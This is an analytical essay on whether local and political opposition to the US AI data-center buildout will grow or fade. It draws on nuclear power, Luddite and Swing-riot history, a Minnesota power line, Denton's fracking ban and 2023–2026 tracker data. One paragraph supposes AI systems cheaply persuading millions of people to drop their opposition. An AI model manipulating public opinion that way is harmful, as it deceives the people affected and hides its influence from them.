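# Will political resistance to the AI buildout grow or dissolve as AI becomes economically dominant?

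## The two predictions and how to tell which is right

The AI buildout is the construction of the data centers, power supply and chip factories that artificial intelligence runs on. Political resistance to it means organized attempts to stop it, delay it or put conditions on it through protest, voting, law or litigation. American communities have fought over data centers since about 2023, and the dispute had reached national politics by the elections of November 2026. Some observers predict a backlash, in which resistance grows as the burdens AI places on ordinary people become visible. Others predict dissolution, in which resistance fades or stops mattering because companies and governments buy consent, override opposition or persuade people.

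Much of the interest in this question comes from people who expect an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, partly by speeding up its own development. If takeoff needs a lot of construction first, a county board that refuses a permit has some influence, however small, on its speed.

### Why software needs land

An AI model is software and costs almost nothing to copy, but training and running it requires computing capacity, or compute. Compute consists of chips in very large buildings, called data centers, that draw electricity day and night. The few companies that build the largest data centers are called hyperscalers, and the best known are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. AI laboratories rent much of their compute from hyperscalers and smaller suppliers.

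Anthropic's contracts show how much its business depends on physical infrastructure. The company, which makes the Claude models, reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases as it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The Financial Times also reported that the company had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not confirm it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the share filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and thought the company would need even more compute than it had already ordered. On that reading, Anthropic's path to takeoff depends on construction at many sites.

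A zoning board can refuse a site's land use, a utility regulator can refuse its power arrangement, and in some cases a governor can stop the whole project. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a body that can stop a project on its own by refusing it.

### The backlash prediction

The case for a growing backlash starts with how unevenly a data center's harms and benefits are distributed. People nearby live with the noise and the new power lines, and they may blame it for their electricity bills. The gains go to users and shareholders around the world, few of whom have any reason to attend a county planning meeting, so the people who attend are mostly those with something to lose. They also have the easier task, because the developer must win at every point where the project can be blocked, while opponents need to win at only one.

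Suppose a project needs approval from five bodies, and each approves nine projects in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so mild skepticism at each step stops four projects in ten. But if a developer applies at three such sites, each decided independently, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.41³, or about 93%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on whether refusals at different sites are independent. Scattered refusals mostly send data centers to the next county. If a whole state adopts a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building new data centers, the developer loses every site in the state at once, and applying at several of them doesn't help.

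The prediction also depends on opposition growing over time. More construction puts data centers near more people, and better AI threatens more jobs. Both should raise the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects a person's vote rather than which side they take. Salience matters because voters who dislike data centers but choose candidates based on grocery prices do not harm the industry.

Anton Leicht's *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, an essay that appears to date from early 2025, uses port automation as a precedent. For about two months, American ports seemed to have a path to automation. The longshoremen's union opposed the idea and it was dropped, even though the economy as a whole stood to gain and rival countries had already automated their ports. Leicht expects "quite a lot of powerful AI longshoremen". The comparison fits the neighbors of a data center fairly well, because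 they too have leverage over a site the project needs. It fits displaced office workers less well. Leicht notes that they are richer and more numerous than dockworkers and less tied to one place. They therefore have more votes but no single site they can shut down.

### The dissolution prediction

Three different routes could lead to the end of effective resistance, and a person may find one plausible and the others not.

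Companies can win consent by paying a town, promising jobs, or letting the public own part of the industry. Eric Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its November 2026 offering for retail investors. Those shareholders have some reason to want the data centers finished, but their stake is small. At the top of the price range Observer gives, a fifth of the $64.4 billion offering is about $13 billion, a little over 1% of a company worth roughly $1.02 trillion. Pension and index funds may add to the public's share. Retail investors also get little control, because one special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

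Falling share prices can even turn owners against building, and a shareholder might then welcome a moratorium. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the hyperscalers' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they published their results for the third quarter of 2026, because investors were alarmed by the cost of AI. Google, Meta and Amazon together had spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in.

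Supporters of the buildout can also override local opposition without changing anyone's mind in the affected town. Campaign spending can help them do this. A super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, can attack a legislator who favors restrictions and frighten the rest. Preemption goes further, because a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to make rules on a subject, so a county's refusal no longer has legal force. Politicians often justify both with the race framing, the argument that the buildout must not slow down because a rival country, usually China, would pull ahead. The port case is a reason not to assume that this argument always wins.

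People could also be persuaded to drop their opposition. Advertising and lobbying have always tried to do this, but AI systems might do it far more cheaply by arguing with millions of people individually. This is the most speculative of the routes and would be the hardest to detect, because someone persuaded by an AI looks much like someone who has reconsidered on their own.

### Sentiment, law and delay

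People who argue over whether resistance is "growing" often mean different things. Some mean public sentiment, both what people tell pollsters and how much they care. Others mean legal restrictions, such as moratoria, zoning rules and court orders. Still others mean construction that opponents have delayed or prevented. Any of these can grow without the others. Most voters in a state may dislike data centers while its legislature does nothing, and a legislature may ban them where no company planned to build. A single zoning board can block a large project in a town where most residents have no opinion.

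The predictions imply different patterns across the three measures:

| | Sentiment | Law | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash | Opposition and salience rise as sites, bills and layoffs accumulate | Restrictions spread from towns to states and beyond | Opponents delay or stop a growing share of planned capacity |
| Consent bought | Opposition softens where the money arrives | Payments and conditions replace bans | Builders finish, at a higher price |
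| Consent overridden | Opposition stays high or hardens | Higher governments cancel local restrictions | Builders finish, after a fight |
| People talked round | Opposition softens although nothing material has changed | Restrictive bills lose their supporters | Builders finish with little fuss |

Polls alone are therefore a poor test. The public would be hostile during a successful backlash, but also after companies and governments had overridden one. Opinion could soften because people got a fair bargain or because propaganda worked, and only the terms on offer would help to distinguish the two. New laws are better evidence if they last. A local ban that a state cancels a year later belongs in the overridden row.

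Delay is the measure that bears most directly on takeoff, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because data centers run late for many reasons. Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) records that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Such a delay can't be attributed to protesters without evidence that they caused it. Counts of blocked projects do capture opponents' victories, but they can overstate the effect on the buildout. If a company loses in one county and builds in the next, the opponents have won a real victory at home, but the company has lost only the months in between.

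### What early forecasters expected

Trevor Klee made the backlash prediction when text-to-image generators were still a novelty, in an essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund. The philanthropic fund estimated a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) by January 1, 2043. Klee argued for 2%, citing the history of nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a concealed near-disaster at a reactor, opened on March 16, 1979. Two days later, a newspaper quoted an executive at Westinghouse, a reactor supplier, complaining that the film slandered a whole industry. Ten days after that, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. Nobody died, but about 200,000 people protested in New York that September, and according to Klee the United States authorized no new reactor construction until 2012,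 though electricity sales roughly doubled in the meantime.

He expected a moderately capable AI system to cause the equivalent accident, either through a widely publicized civilian mistake or in military use. He thought regulation would then make AI as slow and expensive to develop as a new drug, or even a new reactor. He answered the objection that China would go ahead anyway by saying that Chinese officials would also restrict AI once they saw it as a threat to their control.

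The 2% deserves little weight, because Klee chose it for the contest and wrote that he did not understand how anyone could put an exact probability on such a thing. The analogy deserves more weight, but it works only if the accident caused the halt, and a halt that follows an accident may have other causes, such as rising costs.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in May 2023 based on moral stigma. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to make the public see the technology as evil. Researchers would leave the field to keep their friends and reputations, investors would sell, and suppliers would refuse to do business with AI companies. Governments would pass laws only after that, so much of the pressure on AI would come from informal condemnation. Miller was fairly confident that a backlash would come, but much less sure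 that it could slow AI down worldwide.

Investors have so far not behaved as he thought they might. Three and a half years later, Anthropic's public offering was the largest ever. That does not refute him, because he expected unemployment to take five to twenty years to provoke a backlash, which means 2028 at the earliest. A more serious problem for his prediction is that the public may condemn one use of a technology without opposing the technology itself. Moralists have denounced the internet and video games for decades, and both have flourished. Anger about fake pornography could likewise lead to a law that bans it but doesn't restrict the training of larger models.

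Both men expected the public to be revolted by what AI does. Land and electricity bills played almost no part in their forecasts, although these are the grievances that give opponents a veto point.

Leicht also uses the nuclear analogy but draws a less definite conclusion from it. In his account, takeoff makes AI politically important, and the parties then fight over it. When he wrote, much of the technology elite was allied with the Republicans, so he expected Democrats to put support for AI "on the chopping block" when they returned to power. He listed permits for data centers and their energy supply among the things that depend on political support, but he did not forecast a halt lasting decades. Klee and Miller describe a public that turns against AI and does not change its mind, whereas Leicht argues that no majority is permanent, which should also apply to an anti-AI majority. If he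 is right, one bad election for the industry would not be strong evidence that the next will be bad too.

He also fairly sets out the case that resistance will dissolve, citing economic gains, geopolitical pressure and the shrinking influence of people whose work no longer matters. The last is the most troubling. Workers have leverage because they can strike and because governments need their taxes. If AI does their work, both kinds of leverage weaken just when their grievance is greatest. Leicht doubts that this will be enough to dissolve resistance, and he advises even people who want AI to spread as fast as possible to offer the losers something better than a promise of general growth.

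### How far AI is from economic dominance

Both predictions concern a world in which AI dominates the economy, and in late 2026 it does not. Capital spending is the figure that looks most like dominance. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's tally of their October guidance. That is about 0.6% of the world economy, which Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion.

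Revenue is far smaller but growing very fast. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $41 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure is still only about 0.04% of world output over nine months.

Use by ordinary firms has spread more slowly. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17–20% of American businesses reported using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 24.6% by October and 24.2% in the next survey round, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The dip may not reflect a real decline in use, because between those two rounds the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, on the president's orders, and more firms answered that they did not know. Among firms with 250 or more employees,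 the share averaged 40.7% over the six rounds before the change, according to Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

Many of these firms use AI lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

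Construction comes first, so people already see the buildings and power lines, but most of the wealth that might buy their consent has yet to arrive, as have most of the layoffs that might enrage them. A rise in resistance up to 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the dissolution prediction, which mainly concerns what happens once the industry is much richer. If opponents were failing to delay construction even at this stage, when the burdens are visible and little of the money has been handed out, that would count more heavily against the backlash prediction.

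## Earlier buildouts that opposition stopped, and ones it did not

Two earlier disputes, over a power line in Minnesota and gas drilling in a Texas city, are closer to the present fights over data centers than the more famous cases of nuclear power and the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In both disputes, residents tried to use local powers to keep a particular installation away from their homes. People who expect a backlash against AI usually cite nuclear power, and those who expect the backlash to fail usually cite the Luddites, but neither case fits that use very well.

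### American nuclear power

At the start of the 1970s, American utilities expected electricity use to go on doubling about every ten years, and they ordered nuclear reactors to supply it. Published counts of the orders and cancellations differ by a few units in some years, but they agree on the pattern:

| Year | New orders | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
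| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

By the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, utilities had ordered very few reactors for four years and had cancelled about fifty, roughly half of all the cancellations in the table. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Klee points out that nuclear construction peaked worldwide in the year of the accident, but a reactor could take ten years to build, so construction was bound to peak some years after orders did. The long gap in authorizations that followed was largely because utilities weren't applying for them.

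The opponents of nuclear power were people living near the sites, environmental groups and some scientists, and they worried mainly about accidents and radioactive waste. In the spring of 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire. Crowds grew after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and Klee puts attendance at a rally in Washington that May at 65,000. But opponents mostly lost at the ballot box. In June 1976, Californians voted by about two to one against Proposition 15, which would have severely restricted nuclear plants, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November.

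Opponents did better with veto points outside elections. They could contest a plant's federal license twice, before construction and again before operation, and they could go to court. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh environmental effects properly, and licensing slowed for more than a year while the commission rewrote its procedures. States decided whether a plant was needed and how much of its cost a utility could pass on to customers.

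California's legislature used that state power just before the vote on Proposition 15, partly to draw support away from it. One of the laws it passed barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The law, which had looked like the moderate alternative, became an indefinite moratorium because the federal government has never opened a permanent repository for spent reactor fuel.

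Two utilities sued, arguing that the moratorium was preempted because federal law reserves the regulation of nuclear safety to the federal government. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices agreed that a state could not ban reactors on safety grounds, but Congress had left states their traditional authority over the need for power plants, their cost and land use. California said its purpose was economic. Without a disposal site, spent fuel might pile up until reactors had to shut down, leaving customers to pay for idle plants. The Court accepted this explanation and declined to search for a hidden motive. The same moratorium would have been unlawful if the state had justified it on safety grounds.

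A county with no power to license reactors helped stop the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the 1960s at a price of less than $100 million. It finished construction in 1984, and the cost eventually approached $6 billion. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required every operating plant to have an emergency plan, and such plans relied on local police and officials. In 1983 Suffolk County's legislature concluded that people could not evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Federal regulators changed their rules to allow a plan drawn up by the utility alone, and they granted a full operating license in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for a series of rate increases. Shoreham never supplied commercial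 power, and Long Island's customers paid for it through their bills for decades.

Historians and economists still argue over whether opposition or money ended the nuclear buildout. The dates in the table are good evidence that it was money. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but it hardly grew in 1974, after the oil shock, and it never returned to the old pace. Utilities had ordered plants they did not need, and they cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that answers to no state regulator, cancelled eight reactors between 1982 and 1984. A consortium of public utilities in Washington State abandoned two half-built reactors in 1982 and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds the next year. Perhaps the most telling evidence is the four reactors that regulators authorized in 2012, in Georgia and South Carolina, which faced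 little local opposition. The owners of the South Carolina pair gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and the Georgia pair came into service about seven years late at more than twice the original cost estimate.

The other side replies that the costs were partly political. Regulators tightened safety rules throughout the 1970s while critics pressed them to, builders had to tear out and redo finished work, and construction times roughly doubled. High interest rates made delay very expensive. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 10% would owe $1.61 billion after a five-year delay (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). France, the usual comparison, went through the same oil shock but gave opponents far fewer opportunities to intervene, and it finished more than 50 reactors derived from an American design. But France also had little coal or gas of its own, which gave it a much stronger reason to persist.

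Slower growth in demand explains the 1975 collapse in reactor orders better than opposition does, because the timing fits and coal was affected too. Opposition mattered more for plants already under way. It made weak projects weaker, stopped Shoreham, and turned a pause in California into a lasting ban. But the buildout it limited was already far along, and by 1990 the United States had about 110 working reactors producing about a fifth of its electricity.

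### The Luddites and the Swing riots

The first Luddites were mostly fighting over pay, though the movement is famous for hating new machines. It began in Nottinghamshire early in 1811, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Framework knitters, who made stockings on machines that many of them rented, took small wires out of the frames and left them in churches, to be returned if employers met their terms. When employers did not, knitters broke about 60 frames in the village of Arnold on the night of March 11. People had been using such frames for two centuries. The knitters objected to low piece rates, to employers who hired workers without an apprenticeship, and to the wider frames that made cheap goods. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this sort of attack "collective bargaining by riot", and it sometimes worked. Two weeks after the attack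 at Arnold, a public meeting condemned the violence but resolved to put piece rates back up, which calmed the knitters for a time.

In Yorkshire, by contrast, the new shearing frames did replace the croppers, who finished woolen cloth with heavy hand shears. In the spring of 1812 the croppers attacked so many workshops around Leeds that within two weeks they had wrecked most of the frames outside the largest mills or driven the owners to put them out of action.

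These workers had no veto point. Few of them could vote, and in 1809 Parliament had repealed the old law against hiring woolen workers who had not served an apprenticeship. Petitions failed, including one that supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures. Their neighbors did sympathize, and Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite. The government sent in 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament also made frame-breaking punishable by death, when the maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation. In April 1812 armed defenders beat off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Within a generation, the croppers' trade had almost disappeared.

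Hobsbawm thought this quick defeat had given machine-breaking in general a worse reputation than it deserved. Machine-breaking could not stop industrial capitalism, but it could delay new machines in one district. Griffin records that riots in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of widespread use in Somerset until the late 1780s. After Wiltshire workers set fire to mills in 1802, all but the keenest clothiers waited several years before adopting the new finishing machines.

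He also explained why resistance was weaker than one might expect. Owners tended to install machines in good times, when jobs were plentiful and opposition was easy to defuse. By the time a slump came, they had already hired new workers to run the machines, and the old hand workers were outside the factory and could not strike. The same could happen with AI if firms adopt it during a boom.

The Swing riots of 1830 had a different result. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, provided up to half of farm laborers' winter income when done by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine multiplied output per worker by about five, and a water-powered one by about ten. The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

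*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tests whether threshing machines caused the unrest by comparing the locations of machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. Caprettini and Voth located the machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and through agricultural surveys. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without. That difference may not reflect the machines' effect, since farmers who feared a riot might not have bought a machine, and places with machines might have been restless for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay reduced the number of machines for reasons unrelated to unrest. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although before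 1830 they had seen about as much unrest as other parishes.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In the simple comparison, after adjusting for population and other differences, each machine was associated with about 0.35–0.39 additional riots, while the soil-based estimate was about 6.5. Part of the gap is due to patchy records, which show advertisements for threshing machines from only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked them. Caprettini and Voth also found a much weaker link between machines and riots near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work, though they call this finding only suggestive.

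Their study shows that machines led to riots but leaves open whether the riots got rid of the machines. The Swing movement itself was defeated. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them. In *Captain Swing* (1969), still the standard national history, Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that this judicial repression effectively ended the protests. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, followed the unrest to December 1833, by which time it had become infrequent and scattered.

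Nevertheless, many farmers stopped using their machines for a while, either to placate the laborers or because their landlords ordered it, according to Collins in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*. Some had never been very attached to them. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers whose machines had survived the crowds were leaving them out in the open to be broken. Several magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, had to remind the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property, but this protection could not make farmers want to use them.

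Historians disagree somewhat about how long the effect lasted. Hobsbawm wrote that threshing machines did not return "on anything like the old scale" and judged the 1830 riots the most effective machine-breaking of all. Collins describes faster adoption after 1835, as farms needed more labor, and especially after 1850, as workers left the countryside. But he also found that employers were still cautious in the 1860s. Many had at first threshed only wheat by machine and kept barley for the hand threshers, to avoid putting too many people out of work at once. By the 1880s machines threshed nearly all British grain. The two accounts are compatible if the riots caused a sharp pause of about five years, followed by a few decades of caution in the affected districts.

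The rioters' share of the credit is uncertain, and Hobsbawm said he could not separate their influence from the employers' own reluctance to use machines. Employers had little to gain from them because each parish taxed its property holders to support its poor, so a farmer who dismissed his threshers for the winter still helped to feed them. Some parishes paid farmers to keep threshing by hand. Where a machine saved so little, a modest threat of arson could outweigh the saving.

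### The Minnesota power line

In the mid-1970s, two electric cooperatives set out to build a high-voltage line of more than 400 miles from a coal-fired power station in North Dakota to the outskirts of Minneapolis. Farmers in west-central Minnesota did not want the towers in their fields because they feared for their health, expected trouble with irrigation and machinery, and resented a route that crossed farmland to avoid wildlife areas and highways.

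Their counties had zoning powers, but a 1973 state law let the state's Environmental Quality Council choose routes for large power lines, and its decisions overrode county zoning. The cooperatives went to the council and won its approval. Opponents challenged the approval, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 1977.

Farmers then blocked survey crews with tractors. In January 1978 Governor Rudy Perpich, who had publicly sympathized with them, sent about 200 state troopers to protect the crews. Once the towers were up, opponents unbolted them at night, bringing down more than a dozen, and shot out thousands of insulators. The line entered regular service in 1979 and was still carrying power forty years later.

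Sabotage worked for English laborers but failed in Minnesota, probably because of who bore the cost. An English farmer who replaced a broken threshing machine paid for it himself and still lived among the people who had broken it. The Minnesota cooperatives could spread the cost of repairs over all their customers, most of whom lived far from the power line, and they had already spent too much on the power station to leave it unconnected.

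The farmers did win a new right for later landowners. Under a 1977 state law, landowners in the path of a large power line could make the utility buy the whole farm instead of only a strip for the towers. The law made future lines more expensive, but it didn't give anyone the power to refuse one.

### Denton, Texas

Denton, a university city north of Dallas, lies on a large natural gas field called the Barnett Shale and had more than 200 gas wells within its limits. Companies there used hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which forces fluid into rock at high pressure to release the gas. Some wells stood a few hundred feet from houses, and residents complained of noise, fumes and truck traffic. The city council had tried to make companies drill farther from houses, but operators claimed that their older permits exempted them.

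The residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on fracking, and in November 2014 about 59% of voters chose to ban it in the city, although the industry had far outspent the residents. It was the first such ban in Texas. The state's oil and gas association and the Texas land office sued almost immediately.

The legislature acted before the courts could decide. In May 2015 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which preempted local regulation of oil and gas operations. Cities kept some control over surface matters such as traffic, noise and lighting, but only if their rules were "commercially reasonable", a standard that no outright ban could meet. Fracking resumed in Denton within two weeks, and in June the council repealed the ban, which had lasted about seven months, because the city could no longer defend it in court. Members of Congress have since tried to preempt state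 AI laws in the same way.

The industry regained the right to drill in Denton, but the aftermath was less dramatic than either side expected because companies had little use for that right. Gas prices were low, drillers had been leaving the Barnett Shale for years, and by early 2016 almost no rigs were working there.

By contrast, New York's highest court ruled in June 2014 that towns could use zoning to exclude drilling, and that December the governor's administration announced a statewide ban on high-volume fracking. Unlike Denton, the New York towns that had voted against drilling had a state government that agreed with them and a gas industry that was not yet important to the state's economy, though they were no angrier or better organized.

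### What separated the outcomes

The intensity of the opposition explains very little about who won. The Minnesota farmers fought harder and longer than almost anyone else in these disputes, and they lost. California voters sided with the nuclear industry, but it still lost because of a less conspicuous law the legislature had passed that same month.

Which level of government had the final say, and which side it took, mattered much more. Minnesota and Texas overrode their own counties and cities. New York State supported Suffolk County, and together they defeated both the utility and federal regulators. The U.S. Supreme Court protected California from being overridden, as long as the state gave economic reasons. Local refusals seem to last when the next level of government adopts them, and to end soon when it wants the project.

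It also matters how much cooperation a builder still needs after winning in law. Shoreham could not open on its federal license alone while the county withheld its police. English farmers had the support of Parliament and the army, but many still gave up their machines rather than face their neighbors. Once built, the power line required nothing more from the people under it except that they not tamper with its bolts.

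Opponents also did best against projects that were barely worth finishing. By 1980 many reactors were a poor investment, and threshing machines saved little money while labor was cheap and parishes supported the unemployed. Resistance to the AI buildout might likewise work well during a slump in the industry, when companies are already looking for sites to abandon. If AI becomes as profitable as its builders hope, these precedents would be a weaker guide. Delay would cost companies more, but they would also have far more money to outlast it, and governments would have more tax revenue at stake.

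Four disputes cannot show how often opposition succeeds. People remember these four because they were dramatic, and a different selection would give a different impression. For instance, Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, while most of the interstate highway system was built despite opposition from neighborhoods in its path.

Temper and colleagues (2020), in *Movements shaping climate futures*, mapped 649 cases of resistance to energy projects around the world and found that more than a quarter of the projects had been cancelled, suspended or delayed. But such collections include only projects that somebody visibly resisted, so they can't show how often opposition stops proposed projects overall. McAdam and Boudet (2012), in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place*, instead started from American communities where companies had proposed risky energy projects,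 whether or not anyone objected, and found much less organized opposition than the famous cases suggest. If, for example, one project in ten meets organized resistance and a quarter of those stall, opponents stall 25% of the projects they fight but only 2.5% of all proposed projects.

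## Local fights over data centers in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Journalists covering local opposition to data centers usually rely on Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its researchers, led by Miquel Vila, search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for data centers that have met opposition. Like the global map of energy disputes by Temper and colleagues, their counts include only projects that faced opposition.

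| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The series begins with Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* and continues in its *Q2 2025 UPDATE*. The early 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated*, and the next quarter's come from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

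Opposition has clearly grown since 2024, but unevenly. The second quarter of 2025 accounted for $98 billion of that year's $156 billion in affected projects. Data Center Watch called the first quarter of 2026 a "structural shift rather than a cyclical spike", but the value of affected projects fell by almost half in the second quarter. Even so, the 45 projects affected in that second quarter nearly equaled the count for all of 2025.

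Data Center Watch also wrote that the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched all of 2025, but this is wrong for both value and number of projects. The value was lower, at about 83% of the 2025 total, and the number of projects was more than 50% higher than the 48 that Fortune (2026) gives for 2025. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) repeats the claim for both measures. The 2025 value is slightly uncertain, since Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives it as $152 billion in one place and $156 billion in another.

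### What counts as blocked

Adding "blocked" and "delayed" projects together is a bigger problem. Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when officials permanently reject it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and delayed when it has missed its original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. A project delayed by a postponed hearing can therefore add as many dollars to the total as one that was banned.

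Of the first $64 billion, only $18 billion was blocked, and $14 billion of that was a single project west of Phoenix, Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents pressed local officials not to rezone the land. That August, Tract announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts the second proposal as a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked. Without it, opponents had blocked about $4 billion in projects nationwide.

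The three largest delayed projects were all in Virginia and were worth $42.7 billion together. The Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for over 30 data centers, accounted for more than half of that sum. A judge voided its zoning in August 2025, but by October the ruling was on hold and construction could resume, according to Mother Jones (2025).

Vila concedes that the series has other limits. He told WIRED, in an article that Mother Jones reprinted, that more proposals give more communities something to oppose, and that press attention may also feed opposition. The list of groups has a similar weakness. The first count covered only 28 states, while later ones reached 49. The number of groups more than doubled in three months, then rose by just ten in the next three. That pattern could reflect a growing movement or compilers catching up with groups that already existed.

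### Cancelled projects

Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, counted two data center projects cancelled because of local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. A gigawatt supplies about a million American homes.

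More construction probably doesn't explain the whole increase in cancellations. Mother Jones cites an estimate that American spending on data center construction had already passed the 2024 total by August 2025. At that pace, spending would grow by about half over the year, whereas cancellations quadrupled. This is only a rough check, because proposals may have grown faster than spending.

Data center cancellations rose further in 2026, though trackers disagree about the total. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts half of that sum in the third quarter alone. Relae, a climate company with its own tracker, put the third-quarter total at $64 billion. It counted 16 cancellations that quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and blocked four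 with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). With so few projects, one very large campus can change the total by tens of billions of dollars, but both trackers show a steep rise from 2025.

Heatmap's $260 billion looks large beside the $800 billion or more that it expects the largest technology companies to invest in 2026. But a project's announced value may cover many years of construction, and some projects would have failed without any opposition. Bernstein analysts consider only about 35% of planned American sites realistic, according to CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), citing the Financial Times. If they are right, opponents have sometimes defeated a data center that had no customer or no power supply. Meanwhile, developers keep proposing more. Uptime Institute's *Giant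 data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide in six months, each for more than 100 megawatts.

### Power and equipment shortages

Many data centers are late for reasons that have little to do with local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by Sightline Climate, a data firm, that up to half of the world's projects due to open in 2026 could be delayed. About 5 gigawatts were under construction, while up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had also been late. Yet Sightline's database held only nine cancelled projects.

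Sightline did not divide the delays by cause, but it noted that developers who had signed contracts for power and equipment early were opening new capacity quickly. This suggests that shortages are the main constraint, because ordering electrical equipment early would not help much if zoning boards were holding up most of these sites. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* also ranks chips, memory and electricity above local opposition as constraints.

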